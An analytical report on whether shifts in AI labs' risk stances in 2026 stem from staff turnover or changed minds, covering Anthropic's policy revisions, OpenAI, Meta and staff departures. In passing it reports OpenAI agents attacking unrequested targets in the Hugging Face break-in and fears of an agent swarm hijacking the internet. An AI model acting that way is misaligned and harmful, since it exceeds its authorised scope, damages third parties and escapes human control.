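The 91 percent describes increases in uniformity, not changes in an average. Suppose one executive team has three Republicans and two Democrats, and another has two Republicans and three Democrats. If each team replaces one member of its minority party with someone from its majority party, both become more uniform, but together they still have five executives from each party. Similarly, turnover could make each of several labs more uniform in its view of risk without making the industry as a whole more or less worried.

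The records also miss some people and some changes of party. Fos and colleagues found a unique match for only 54 percent of executives. For voters in a commercial database that begins in 2014, they assumed that the first party on record had also applied in earlier years, which hides any earlier switch. The figure for switching is therefore probably too low, but switching would have to be many times more common to match turnover. The figure for departures is slightly too high, because the researchers counted anyone who dropped out of a firm's list of top earners. They checked 100 such cases and found that 85 had actually left.

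An earlier version of the paper, with data to 2020, attributed part of the trend to a growing share of Republicans among executives. Data from after 2020 make that explanation less convincing. Among executives with a party affiliation, the Republican share rose from 70 percent in 2008 to 73 percent in 2016, then fell to 66 percent by 2022, while executives continued to sort themselves by party. The newer version instead emphasises this sorting, which sped up after the 2016 presidential election. The researchers found a similar increase within states and within industries, so Republicans and Democrats moving to different ones does not fully explain it.

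### Central bankers

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, may be the most similar of the four groups to an AI lab's leadership. It is a small group of specialists who make consequential decisions under uncertainty, and outsiders study their remarks for signs that they have changed their minds. Observers call members hawks if they prioritize fighting inflation and doves if they care more about jobs and growth.

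*In Fed Watchers' Eyes* (Istrefi, 2019) classifies the 130 people who served on the committee between 1960 and 2015, using about 20,000 articles and reports from newspapers and other financial media. *Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2018, revised 2021) gives the totals. The press consistently saw 39 percent of members as hawks and 30 percent as doves. Another 24 percent were "swingers", who changed camps while on the committee, and 7 percent remained unknown. Excluding the unknowns, about a quarter of members switched.

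That is well above the rate in the public surveys. If a different 1.6 percent of people made a lasting change of mind every two years, as on the abortion question, about 8 percent would have changed after ten years. The comparison is loose, because Istrefi counted members as swingers even if they changed camps for only a few years. Still, it suggests that experts who have to act on new evidence may change their minds more often than people answering questions about general social attitudes.

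Swingers also served longer, with a median of 10.8 years on the committee, against 6.7 for hawks and 5.3 for doves. Long service gives a member more time to change camps and journalists more time to notice. It also means that swingers' share of the committee at any one time was larger than their share of all members. If each group's median is close to its average, swingers accounted for roughly 37 percent of all the years that members served.

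Bordo and Istrefi identify three periods of major swings: the high inflation of the 1970s, the debate over price stability and inflation targets in the early 1990s, and the late 1990s, when the chairman, Alan Greenspan, changed his view of productivity and inflation. Each time, members were responding to the same events or arguments. The pattern fits a group in which most members keep their views until something important happens, though journalists may be quicker to relabel people at such times.

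The number of swingers doesn't show how much of the committee's movement came from switching and how much from appointments. Suppose a committee of twelve has six hawks and six doves. Inflation rises, and within a year three doves become hawks. Over the next nine years, three hawks retire and doves replace them. Only three of the fifteen people who served switched, but they account for all of the movement in the first year and half of it over the decade. To calculate the split, a researcher would have to list who joined, left and switched each year. In a lab, too, a small group of people who change their minds together can cause a sudden shift in stance, even if turnover matters more over the long run.

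Who joined the committee clearly mattered. Bordo and Istrefi found that between 1987 and 2007, a more hawkish committee set higher interest rates than a standard formula based on the state of the economy would predict. Members were more likely to be hawks if they had studied at universities linked to the Chicago school of economics, which emphasised the money supply as the cause of inflation. Members born during the Great Depression were less likely to be hawks than those born before it.

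Members' views also depended on who chose them. Half of the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks were hawks, compared with a quarter of the governors in Washington, whom the US president nominates. Some regional banks, such as Cleveland's, had mostly hawkish presidents throughout the period. A lab could likewise keep a particular view of risk for decades if each generation of leaders chose successors who shared it.

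Istrefi's labels record how the press saw members, which may differ from what they believed. Journalists judged members partly by their background and political supporters, as well as by their speeches and votes. Because a member's education doesn't change, the labels may be more stable than the member's beliefs, and the link between Chicago and hawkishness may partly reflect what journalists expected. Istrefi did find that the labels agreed well with members' preferred interest rates and forecasts, which became public only years later. But the labels are too coarse to show when a hawk becomes much more worried about inflation.

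The voting record would have been a worse guide, because only 7 percent of votes in the sample were dissents and about 40 percent of members never dissented. Bordo and Istrefi cite an estimate that members disagreed internally about 30 percent of the time under Greenspan, although only 7.5 percent of votes were dissents. If lab executives are as reluctant to disagree in public, outsiders will see a lab change its stance without seeing the disagreements that came before, and may assume everyone changed their minds when only a few people did.

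### Employees of a technology firm

The email study by Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues has the setting most like an AI lab. They analysed about 10 million internal emails from a midsized technology firm and measured how closely each employee's writing style matched that of the colleagues they corresponded with. They repeated the measurement over time, so they could follow people from their arrival onwards.

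Employees who quickly adopted their colleagues' style were less likely to be dismissed, but no less likely to quit. Those who adopted it but later drifted away from it were more likely to quit. Comparing stayers with leavers at a single date would miss these histories, because someone who quit after drifting away may have looked like a typical employee a year earlier.

The study provides less evidence about selection in hiring, because it followed people the firm had already hired. It also doesn't show that a drift in style caused anyone to resign, because people who have already decided to leave may stop trying to fit in or start writing to different colleagues.

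A lab has the messages needed to repeat this analysis, though style is a better sign of fitting in than of belief. Reading messages for opinions about risk would measure belief more directly, but employees who knew about it would probably become more careful about what they wrote.

The four bodies of evidence compare as follows:

| Group | What researchers tracked | Change within individuals | Part played by turnover | Main difference from risk beliefs at a lab |
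|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | Answers to 183 questions, given three times in four years | Lasting change was rare on most questions, and commoner where events or leaders had shifted | Inferred from the lack of individual change | Most questions concern long-familiar issues |
| Executives of large listed firms | Party in voter records, 2008–2022 | Switching explains 4.5 percent of increases in uniformity | Explains 91 percent of increases in uniformity | A party is a category, and uniformity isn't an average |
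| Federal Reserve policymakers | Hawk or dove labels in the press, 1960–2015 | 24 percent changed camps | Composition affected interest rates, but its share of the committee's movement is unclear | Labels are coarse and partly reflect background |
| Staff of a technology firm | Similarity of email style to colleagues' | Recruits differed in how quickly they adapted | Declining fit often came before resignation | Style isn't belief |

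### Why beliefs about AI risk may change faster

Turnover would probably explain less of a change in risk beliefs than the 91 percent that Fos and colleagues found for party affiliation, because people can revise a probability by any amount, whereas a voter can lose most of their enthusiasm for a party and stay registered with it for years.

A survey that sorts people into categories can miss changes of mind, as the invented lab from earlier shows. The lab's average belief fell from 20 to 12 percent, while its stayers went from 15 to 18 percent, its leavers were at 40 and its recruits at 8. Suppose a survey records only whether each person puts the risk above 20 percent, and everyone holds their group's average belief. Only the twenty leavers ever count as worried, so the worried share of the staff falls from 20 percent to zero entirely because of turnover. The survey misses the stayers'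 change of mind because they were below 20 percent on both dates.

Few of the executives ever changed party, but their share sales suggest that their expectations shifted within weeks of an election. Fos and colleagues found that in the month of the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections, executives whose party had won became 4.5 percentage points less likely to sell shares in their company than colleagues at the same firm whose party had lost. The average rate of selling was 12 percent a month. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that the winners had become more optimistic about their company.

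They also found no clear gap of this kind in 2008 or 2012, so expectations don't always move after an election. When expectations did move, the same news affected Republicans and Democrats differently. Lab employees could split in a similar way over an accident, with some taking it as proof that the systems are dangerous and others as proof that the company can contain them. The average might then hardly change, even though many people had changed their minds.

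However, a stated probability is easier to change for no lasting reason than party membership is. Someone who says 10 percent in March and 15 in June may have learned something or may have picked a different round number. Party membership is steadier, and Kiley and Vaisey found that changes in it tended to last, which they attributed to membership being partly a public act. A lab survey would therefore probably record more lasting change than a study of party membership, but also much more noise.

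Evidence about AI also arrives quickly, which is another reason to expect more updating. Members of the public rarely changed their minds about abortion or gender roles in a four-year period, but most people got little new information on either subject in those years. The clearest updating followed a new president, a financial crisis or a rapid shift among political leaders. The Federal Reserve's swings also followed major economic events or new arguments about them. Lab staff see new models every few months, and events such as the Hugging Face break-in can test their expectations directly.

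Frequent news doesn't always change people's minds, though. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee see the same economic data, yet most kept the same label throughout their service. They also find out within a few years whether inflation has risen, whereas a researcher who expects an AI catastrophe by 2040 can treat each quiet year as compatible with that belief, and a colleague who doubts it can treat each accident as a problem that engineers will fix. Staff who have argued about AI risk for a decade may have settled views on it, as other people do on abortion.

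Even if lab staff change their minds unusually often, turnover may still matter more at a lab that is growing fast. Suppose recruits' risk estimates are always 10 points lower than those of existing staff. At a company of constant size that replaces 11 percent of its staff in a year, roughly the rate among the executives, hiring lowers the average estimate by 1.1 points. At a lab that doubles in size, hiring lowers it by 5 points. If an event raised the stayers' estimates by 3 points, the average would rise at the company but still fall at the lab.

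## Risk statements and policies under leaders who stayed

Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since he co-founded it. In February 2026 the company dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell short, and in September he called on the whole industry to slow down. A change of chief executive can't explain either move. Sam Altman at OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, Elon Musk at xAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind have also led their organisations for years, so a change of leader can't explain shifts in what they say either.

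### What a fixed leader rules out

If the small group that makes a lab's decisions keeps the same members, any change in the belief behind those decisions comes from updating or reweighting. Updating is plausible even among founders, since many founder-led firms in the Stanford study changed their blueprint. But the staff below can turn over, and new employees can press a leader who hasn't changed their mind to act differently.

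Leaders who stay may also be unusually flexible. On the Federal Reserve's committee, the members who switched camps served longest. A chief executive who refuses to change position may lose the job, so evidence from long-serving leaders could overstate how often leaders change their minds.

A policy can also loosen while its author becomes more worried. Suppose an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent if every lab races ahead, 19 percent if only hers pauses, and 10 percent if all of them pause. She thinks a pause is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least 3 points. If r is the probability that the others would follow her, a pause lowers the risk by

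r × 10 + (1 − r) × 1 points.

When r is 50 percent, the reduction is 5.5 points, so she promises to pause and her overall risk estimate is 14.5 percent. If r falls to 10 percent, the reduction is only 1.9 points, so she drops the promise and her estimate rises to 20 percent. She has changed her mind about what other people will do, but not about the technology. She would still support a joint slowdown, because it would halve the risk.

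### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for handling catastrophic risks, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also replaces some hard commitments with public goals on which the company grades itself, and requires regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review of them.

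Anthropic (2026) blamed three problems in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company alone might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers.

None of this was a claim that AI had become safer. Anthropic says in the announcement that its models now pass most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though it can't show that the risk is high either. Slower laboratory trials hadn't settled the question, partly because more powerful models came out before the trials ended.

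In January, Amodei (2026) had used *The Adolescence of Technology* to criticise the "quasi-religious" way some people discussed AI risk in 2023 and 2024. But he also wrote that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. If he meant it, the lab loosened its stance while its leader was growing more worried.

A changed view of other people's behaviour fits the February change better, though Anthropic was disappointed mainly with governments. Its announcement credits OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting similar policies within months of the first version. Anthropic said it had hoped governments would see the danger by the time the hardest safeguards came due, but that they had moved slowly and put competitiveness first. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does address rivals, in an appendix headed "Commitments Related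 to Competitors". But earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

Incentives could have produced the same decision. Anthropic dropped the old pledge before its models reached the levels that might have triggered an expensive pause. The company says it could have kept the pledge and defined the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but refused because that would have defeated the purpose. A sceptic can reply that dropping the pledge gave it the same freedom more openly. The stated reasons are credible, since a pause by one company would do little if others carried on, but a company that mostly wanted to keep up with competitors would give the same reasons.

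The policy's wording is a poor measure of anyone's beliefs. Anthropic issued four further versions by 8 July, and Amodei probably did not change his mind about the danger each time.

### Anthropic calls for a slowdown

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that over the previous few months he had "become convinced" that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

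Amodei claimed to have changed his mind, and both of his reasons were recent events that could reasonably have moved him. But it's less clear which belief had changed. He wrote that a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models in an extra year or two. Someone could come to favour a slowdown for that reason alone, without changing their estimate of the danger.

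Like Anthropic's February change, Amodei's September proposal separated what the company would do alone from what everyone should do. He offered to give independent evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic whatever its rivals did, but limits on the pace of progress were to come through agreement among companies, and then among countries. Between February and September, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Over the course of 2026, he changed his account of how fast AI was moving but hardly changed his complaint about governments.

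The incentives reading is somewhat persuasive. When the essay appeared, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that everyone obeys would help the leading company stay ahead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that some readers saw the essay as marketing for the share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little.

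Anthropic announced restrictions on itself at the end of November, after listing earlier that month, which suggests that the essay was not only marketing for the share sale. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. But a listed company still has a reputation to protect, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The restrictions may have hurt the company less than they seemed to, although other news could have moved the price.

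Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving future models until 14 days after training, though Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. Häggström had earlier compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thought that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 12 weeks.

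A short wait fits both an executive who sees little point in stopping alone and one who mainly wants his rivals to stop. Anthropic's speed doesn't distinguish these motives either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. This looks bad beside the essay, but much of that year's acceleration may have come before September, and it may even be what alarmed Amodei. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay in January if its safeguards aren't ready, and whether it does so will be a more telling sign.

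On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing authoritarian states that might get ahead, the benefits of AI, and his belief that people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would help to separate his view of the risk from his view of rivals. A yes would mean that his objection is about what others would do, while a no would mean that it is about the benefits of AI or how dangerous he thinks it is. thezvi expects a no, and complains that Amodei asserts that safe development is possible without arguing for it.

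On the evidence so far, Amodei probably changed his mind in the summer of 2026, mainly about how fast AI was advancing and what researchers could do with more time. It is unlikely that he made the February move because he thought AI was less risky than before, since everything he and the company published around then suggests the opposite. Incentives may have influenced both moves, but the public record doesn't show how much, or whether pressure from Anthropic's growing staff mattered more.

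### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI is a less clear case because the people around Altman changed. The board removed him in November 2023, but he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of those directors, left the company in May 2024, and Jakub Pachocki replaced him.

Altman sounded calmer after these changes. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely, contrasts his 2023 warning of "lights out for all of us" with a 2025 post predicting that the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". Over the same period he went from urging senators to license AI companies to telling them that requiring government approval would be "disastrous". The departures can't directly explain a change in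 one man's words. They may have left him with fewer sceptical colleagues to satisfy, but he could also have become less worried after releasing several models without a disaster, or adjusted to the political turn against regulation in Washington.

In 2026 Altman moved the other way, and this time OpenAI kept the same chief scientist. In reply to Amodei's September essay, Altman said that he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Days earlier, OpenAI had added Paul Christiano to its board. Christiano expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better safety methods, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His appointment changed the membership of the board that oversees Altman, but the discussions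 Altman described had begun before it.

Pachocki's influence may also have grown. In September he wrote that the times called for "extreme caution", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In an essay on 22 November, he asked developers to agree on how to measure progress and what monitoring they needed before going further. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman built on his essay in a company post, which Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people and wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future to it. This sequence would fit the company giving Pachocki's views more weight, though the three men may simply have agreed on the plan and published it in stages.

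Altman presented his own position as a change. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he wrote that limits were "not a natural position" for him to be excited about. People are slightly more believable when they argue against their known preferences, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want shared limits. It had paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals were being as careful.

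In November 2025, long before it favoured a slowdown, OpenAI also wrote that the whole field might have to consider one as systems came closer to improving themselves. If OpenAI's leaders believed that in 2025 and thought in 2026 that self-improving systems were near, they had changed their minds about timing but may have kept the rest of their view of the risk.

Zuckerberg has run Meta throughout, so a new chief executive can't explain any shift in the company's stance, but it remains unclear whether he would have changed his mind or begun listening to different people. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist who dismissed fears of extinction as "complete B.S.", has left, and Alexandr Wang now leads the company's AI work. LeCun's departure doesn't show how far Zuckerberg ever agreed with him. In 2024, when LeCun was still there, Zuckerberg said that worrying about AI and biological weapons "makes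 a lot of sense", but called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk.

### What the leaders have said, and to whom

A series of probabilities given by the same leader over time would be the simplest evidence of a changed mind. The table lists some of the best-known statements by four leaders, in their exact words where a source quotes them.

| Leader | Date and audience | Statement | Source | Change since the previous statement? |
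|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2025, journalists | 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios | First statement listed |
| Amodei | September 2026, CNN viewers | On the right paths "the chance of something going wrong is very low" | IBTimes Australia | Can't tell: it assumes the right paths |
| Amodei | November 2026, readers of his website | "with the right choices, we can make them very small" | Amodei | None visible |
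| Altman | 2015, a technology conference | "AI will probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" | Future of Life Institute | First statement listed |
| Altman | 2023, an interviewer | "lights out for all of us" | Future of Life Institute | Can't tell: an outcome without a probability |
| Altman | 2025, readers of his blog | "impressive but manageable" | Future of Life Institute | Calmer tone, but about how the change will feel |
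| Altman | November 2026, followers on X | "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" | NDTV Profit | More worried tone, no probability |
| Musk | 2014, the public | Humanity's "biggest existential threat" | Future of Life Institute | First statement listed |
| Musk | September 2023, US senators | "some chance – above zero – that AI will kill us all" | Future of Life Institute | Can't tell: the earlier remark ranks threats |
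| Musk | October 2024, a Saudi investment summit | "10-20% chance AI goes bad" | Future of Life Institute | Can't tell: "bad" may not mean that everyone dies |
| Hassabis | October 2023, newspaper readers | "We must take the risks of AI as seriously as other major global challenges" | Future of Life Institute | First statement listed |
| Hassabis | 2025, magazine readers | "it could also be terribly destructive" | Future of Life Institute | Can't tell: neither remark gives a probability |

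No leader in the table gives a probability for the same event twice, so the table contains no measured change in risk belief. None of the statements includes both a catastrophe and a date. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, came closer than any of the leaders when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the same one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, but it gives no probability.

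According to Axios, people use "doom" for outcomes ranging from terrorists armed with AI to systems that escape all control. Musk could believe that AI has a 15 percent chance of going bad and a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, in which case both of his later statements would be true.

Amodei's case is even harder because he has stopped giving an overall figure. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his objection that a percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments choose. The objection is reasonable, but leaving out the figure hides part of what he believes. Suppose he puts the risk at 5 percent on the right path and 45 percent on the wrong one. If he thinks the two paths are equally likely, his overall estimate is 25 percent. If he loses some faith in other companies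 and gives the right path only a 40 percent chance, his estimate rises to 29 percent, but he could still say everything he said on CNN.

Amodei may have changed how he talks about risk more than what he believes about it. In NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* (2026), he says he used to quote overall probabilities because they were an easy way to express "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". But few people would describe a one-in-four chance of things going really badly that way. He was also speaking weeks before the share sale, when a large round number could have alarmed investors.

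Leaders have some reason to shade the truth for every audience. Musk gave his range of 10 to 20 percent at an investment summit, where a founder may want to sound both candid and ambitious. When Altman spoke to senators, he also made requests about how they should regulate his company. Short endorsements can also suggest more agreement than there is. Musk answered Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk then said research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

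Journalists and campaigners then choose which remarks to repeat. NDTV Profit described Amodei as backing "apocalypse fears" in its headline and included "not all that high" only in the article. The Future of Life Institute collects statements about extreme risk, so its list will tend to miss times when a leader spoke about AI without mentioning disaster. The list also dates Hassabis's comparison with other global challenges to 2024, although the newspaper article it links to is from October 2023. An error like that could put a remark on the wrong side of an event that supposedly changed someone's mind.

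Recruits are perhaps the most important audience for telling turnover from persuasion. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. thezvi worries that candidates may praise it just to show that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about what recruits want. Either way, a leader's warnings about risk affect who applies. If Amodei's September essay attracted more worried applicants, Anthropic's average risk belief would rise through hiring, even though the change began with a chief executive who stayed.

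## What hiring, departures, open letters and surveys reveal about lab staff

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, so most of the people who work for Amodei arrived after 2024. Outsiders have four kinds of evidence about lab staff: headcounts, departures, open letters and surveys. Each bears on a different part of the identity that splits a change in a lab's average risk belief:

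M1 − M0 = (S1 − S0) + e(J − S1) − x(L − S0).

Headcounts give a minimum for e, the joiners' share of the later staff. Departures provide a little evidence about L, the leavers' average belief. Letters and surveys provide some evidence about beliefs, but they seldom cover the same people twice, which is necessary to measure S1 − S0.

### Headcounts

If a lab had N0 employees on one date and N1 on a later one, at most N0 of the later staff can have been there on the earlier date. The joiners' share is therefore at least

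1 − N0/N1.

Anthropic's figures come from the registration statement it filed in October before selling shares to the public, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). Its staff grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, so it had roughly 1,960 people a year earlier. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

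The recent figure for OpenAI is less reliable. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, two people told the Financial Times in March that the company had 4,500 staff and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters couldn't verify this. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and files no prospectus of its own, so it can't be added to the table.

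| Lab | Earlier headcount | Later headcount | Least share who joined in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 300, late 2023 | 5,300, September 2026 | 94% |
| Anthropic | 940, end of 2024 | 5,300, September 2026 | 82% |
| Anthropic | about 1,960, September 2025 | 5,300, September 2026 | 63% |
| OpenAI | 770, late 2023 | 4,500, March 2026 | 83% |
| OpenAI | 4,500, March 2026 | 8,000, planned for December 2026 | 44%, if it met the plan |

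These are minimum shares because some of the earlier staff will have left, but at this rate of growth departures hardly change them. If Anthropic lost 13 percent of its people a year, the average in the Stanford study, about 740 of the original 940 would remain, and people who joined since the end of 2024 would make up 86 percent of staff instead of 82.

Growth this fast can move the average belief a long way even if nobody leaves. Suppose Anthropic's 940 early employees stayed and put the risk of some catastrophe at 20 percent, while the 4,360 recruits put it at 10. The average would fall to 11.8 percent. To keep it at 20, the early employees would have to raise their own estimate to 66 percent. If the early employees stayed at 20 percent and the recruits were at 30 instead, the average would rise to 28.2 percent.

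Much therefore depends on whether recruits are more or less worried than existing staff, and there is little evidence on that. The Financial Times' sources expected most of OpenAI's recruits to work in product development, engineering, research and sales. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts whether people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Answers differed widely by occupation, with safety researchers averaging 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

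If lab staff differ in the same way, hiring mostly engineers and salespeople will make a lab's staff less worried on average. But Field's sample had only 10 safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, and 18 people from industry, who may not have worked at frontier labs. Labs also choose among applicants, and Amodei has claimed that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. The prospect of a stock-market listing may have attracted different recruits in 2026. The sign of J − S1 is therefore unknown at both labs.

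Most recruits also have little say in what a lab does. Under the share structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust of financially disinterested outsiders elects a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi expects the founders to largely run the company indefinitely. People who joined after 2024 make up at least 82 percent of the staff but probably have a much smaller share of the influence, so the average belief among staff could have changed a lot while the belief behind Anthropic's decisions stayed the same.

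### Departures

Headcounts show only the net change in staff. Anthropic's 4,360 extra people could have come from 4,360 hires and no departures, or from 5,360 hires and 1,000 departures. Some investors publish estimates of how many employees each lab keeps, but estimates based on online career profiles depend on people updating their profiles promptly, and an investor may own shares in one of the companies being compared. Even an exact retention rate would give only x, the share who left, and not what they believed.

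To learn what departing staff believe, outsiders have to rely on what those staff say. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that two researchers resigned in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, in part to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, citing ethical concerns. Neither reason is a belief about risk, since a person can object to a company on ethical grounds without expecting a catastrophe.

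OpenAI lost three more people from safety and ethics roles in the summer. Johannes Heidecke, who led its Safety Systems team, announced his departure in July. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year. Josh Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team before becoming chief futurist, reportedly left too. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* gives no reason for any of the departures and cautions that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement. Jan Leike and Sutskever had jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI. Leike resigned shortly after Sutskever in 2024 and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety.

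Reorganisation may explain some of these exits. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team early in 2026 and moved some responsibility for safety closer to the researchers who build its models. The change could help safety staff catch problems earlier, or it could leave fewer people with the independence to object to a release. Either way, influence shifts among staff before anyone resigns. If the head of a disbanded team then leaves, it may be because they no longer have a job worth doing, and the lab's stance may already have changed through this reweighting of influence.

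The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October, Wang, Balesni and Korbak, also count as leavers, but their departure must have barely changed the average risk estimate among staff. Even if all three put the risk at 50 percent and everyone else put it at 10, removing three people from a staff of 4,500 would lower the average by less than 0.03 percentage points. If the dismissals changed OpenAI noticeably, they did so by removing influential people or by making others more cautious about what they said.

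The best-known resignation of the year came in early September, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

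Public resignations can make resignations over beliefs look far more common than they are, because very few people hear about an engineer who leaves for a shorter commute. Suppose a lab of 5,000 loses 13 percent of its staff in a year, or 650 people. Ten of them resign in protest, and reporters cover all ten along with ten other well-known people who leave. Protests then make up half of the departures the public hears about, but only about 1.5 percent of all departures.

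Public warnings from departing staff also make leavers as a group seem more worried than they are, because people with milder doubts are probably less likely to speak out. Counting only those who speak out also misses people who leave because of their beliefs but keep quiet, perhaps to protect their next job.

The departures from Google in 2026 show that prominent people can leave a lab for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Jeff Dean, one of its most influential AI leaders, left to found a start-up and took at least three well-known colleagues with him. *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Nobel laureate John Jumper went to Anthropic and Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the departures to frustration with Google's competitive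 position and the appeal of rivals that were about to list on the stock market. These researchers may also have had views about risk, but nothing in the reports suggests that those views made them leave.

In the same shake-up, Hassabis handed daily control of Google DeepMind to his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in August and became the lab's chairman. He can still influence its direction, but the change of leadership could explain a later shift in the lab's stance.

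Moves between labs can lower the average estimate of risk at both labs without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one lab has 100 people who put the risk at 10 percent on average, and another has 100 who put it at 30 percent. Ten people who put it at 20 percent move from the first lab to the second. The first lab's average falls to 8.9 percent because it has lost people who were more worried than their colleagues. The second lab's average falls to 29.1 percent because it has gained people who were less worried than their new colleagues. The average across all 200 people is still 20 percent.

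Money affects when people leave. At the end of June, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth about $98 billion more than employees would have to pay to exercise them, but only about half of that value was in options they could already exercise. An employee who has grown alarmed may delay leaving until they can exercise the rest. Under the prospectus, eligible employees could transfer up to 10 percent of their restricted shares from the first day of trading, and another 35 percent after the company published its results for 2026. A wave of resignations soon after those results might therefore reflect new wealth or year-old worries more than any recent change in the technology.

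### What insiders say about their colleagues

Coxon also compared his two employers. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would behave as responsibly. Few people can compare the labs from the inside, so his account is useful, but it is one person's impression. He worked on training models and may have known few people in sales or policy. He also saw the labs at different times. If OpenAI's staff became more worried after he left, part of the difference he described is due to when he worked at each lab.

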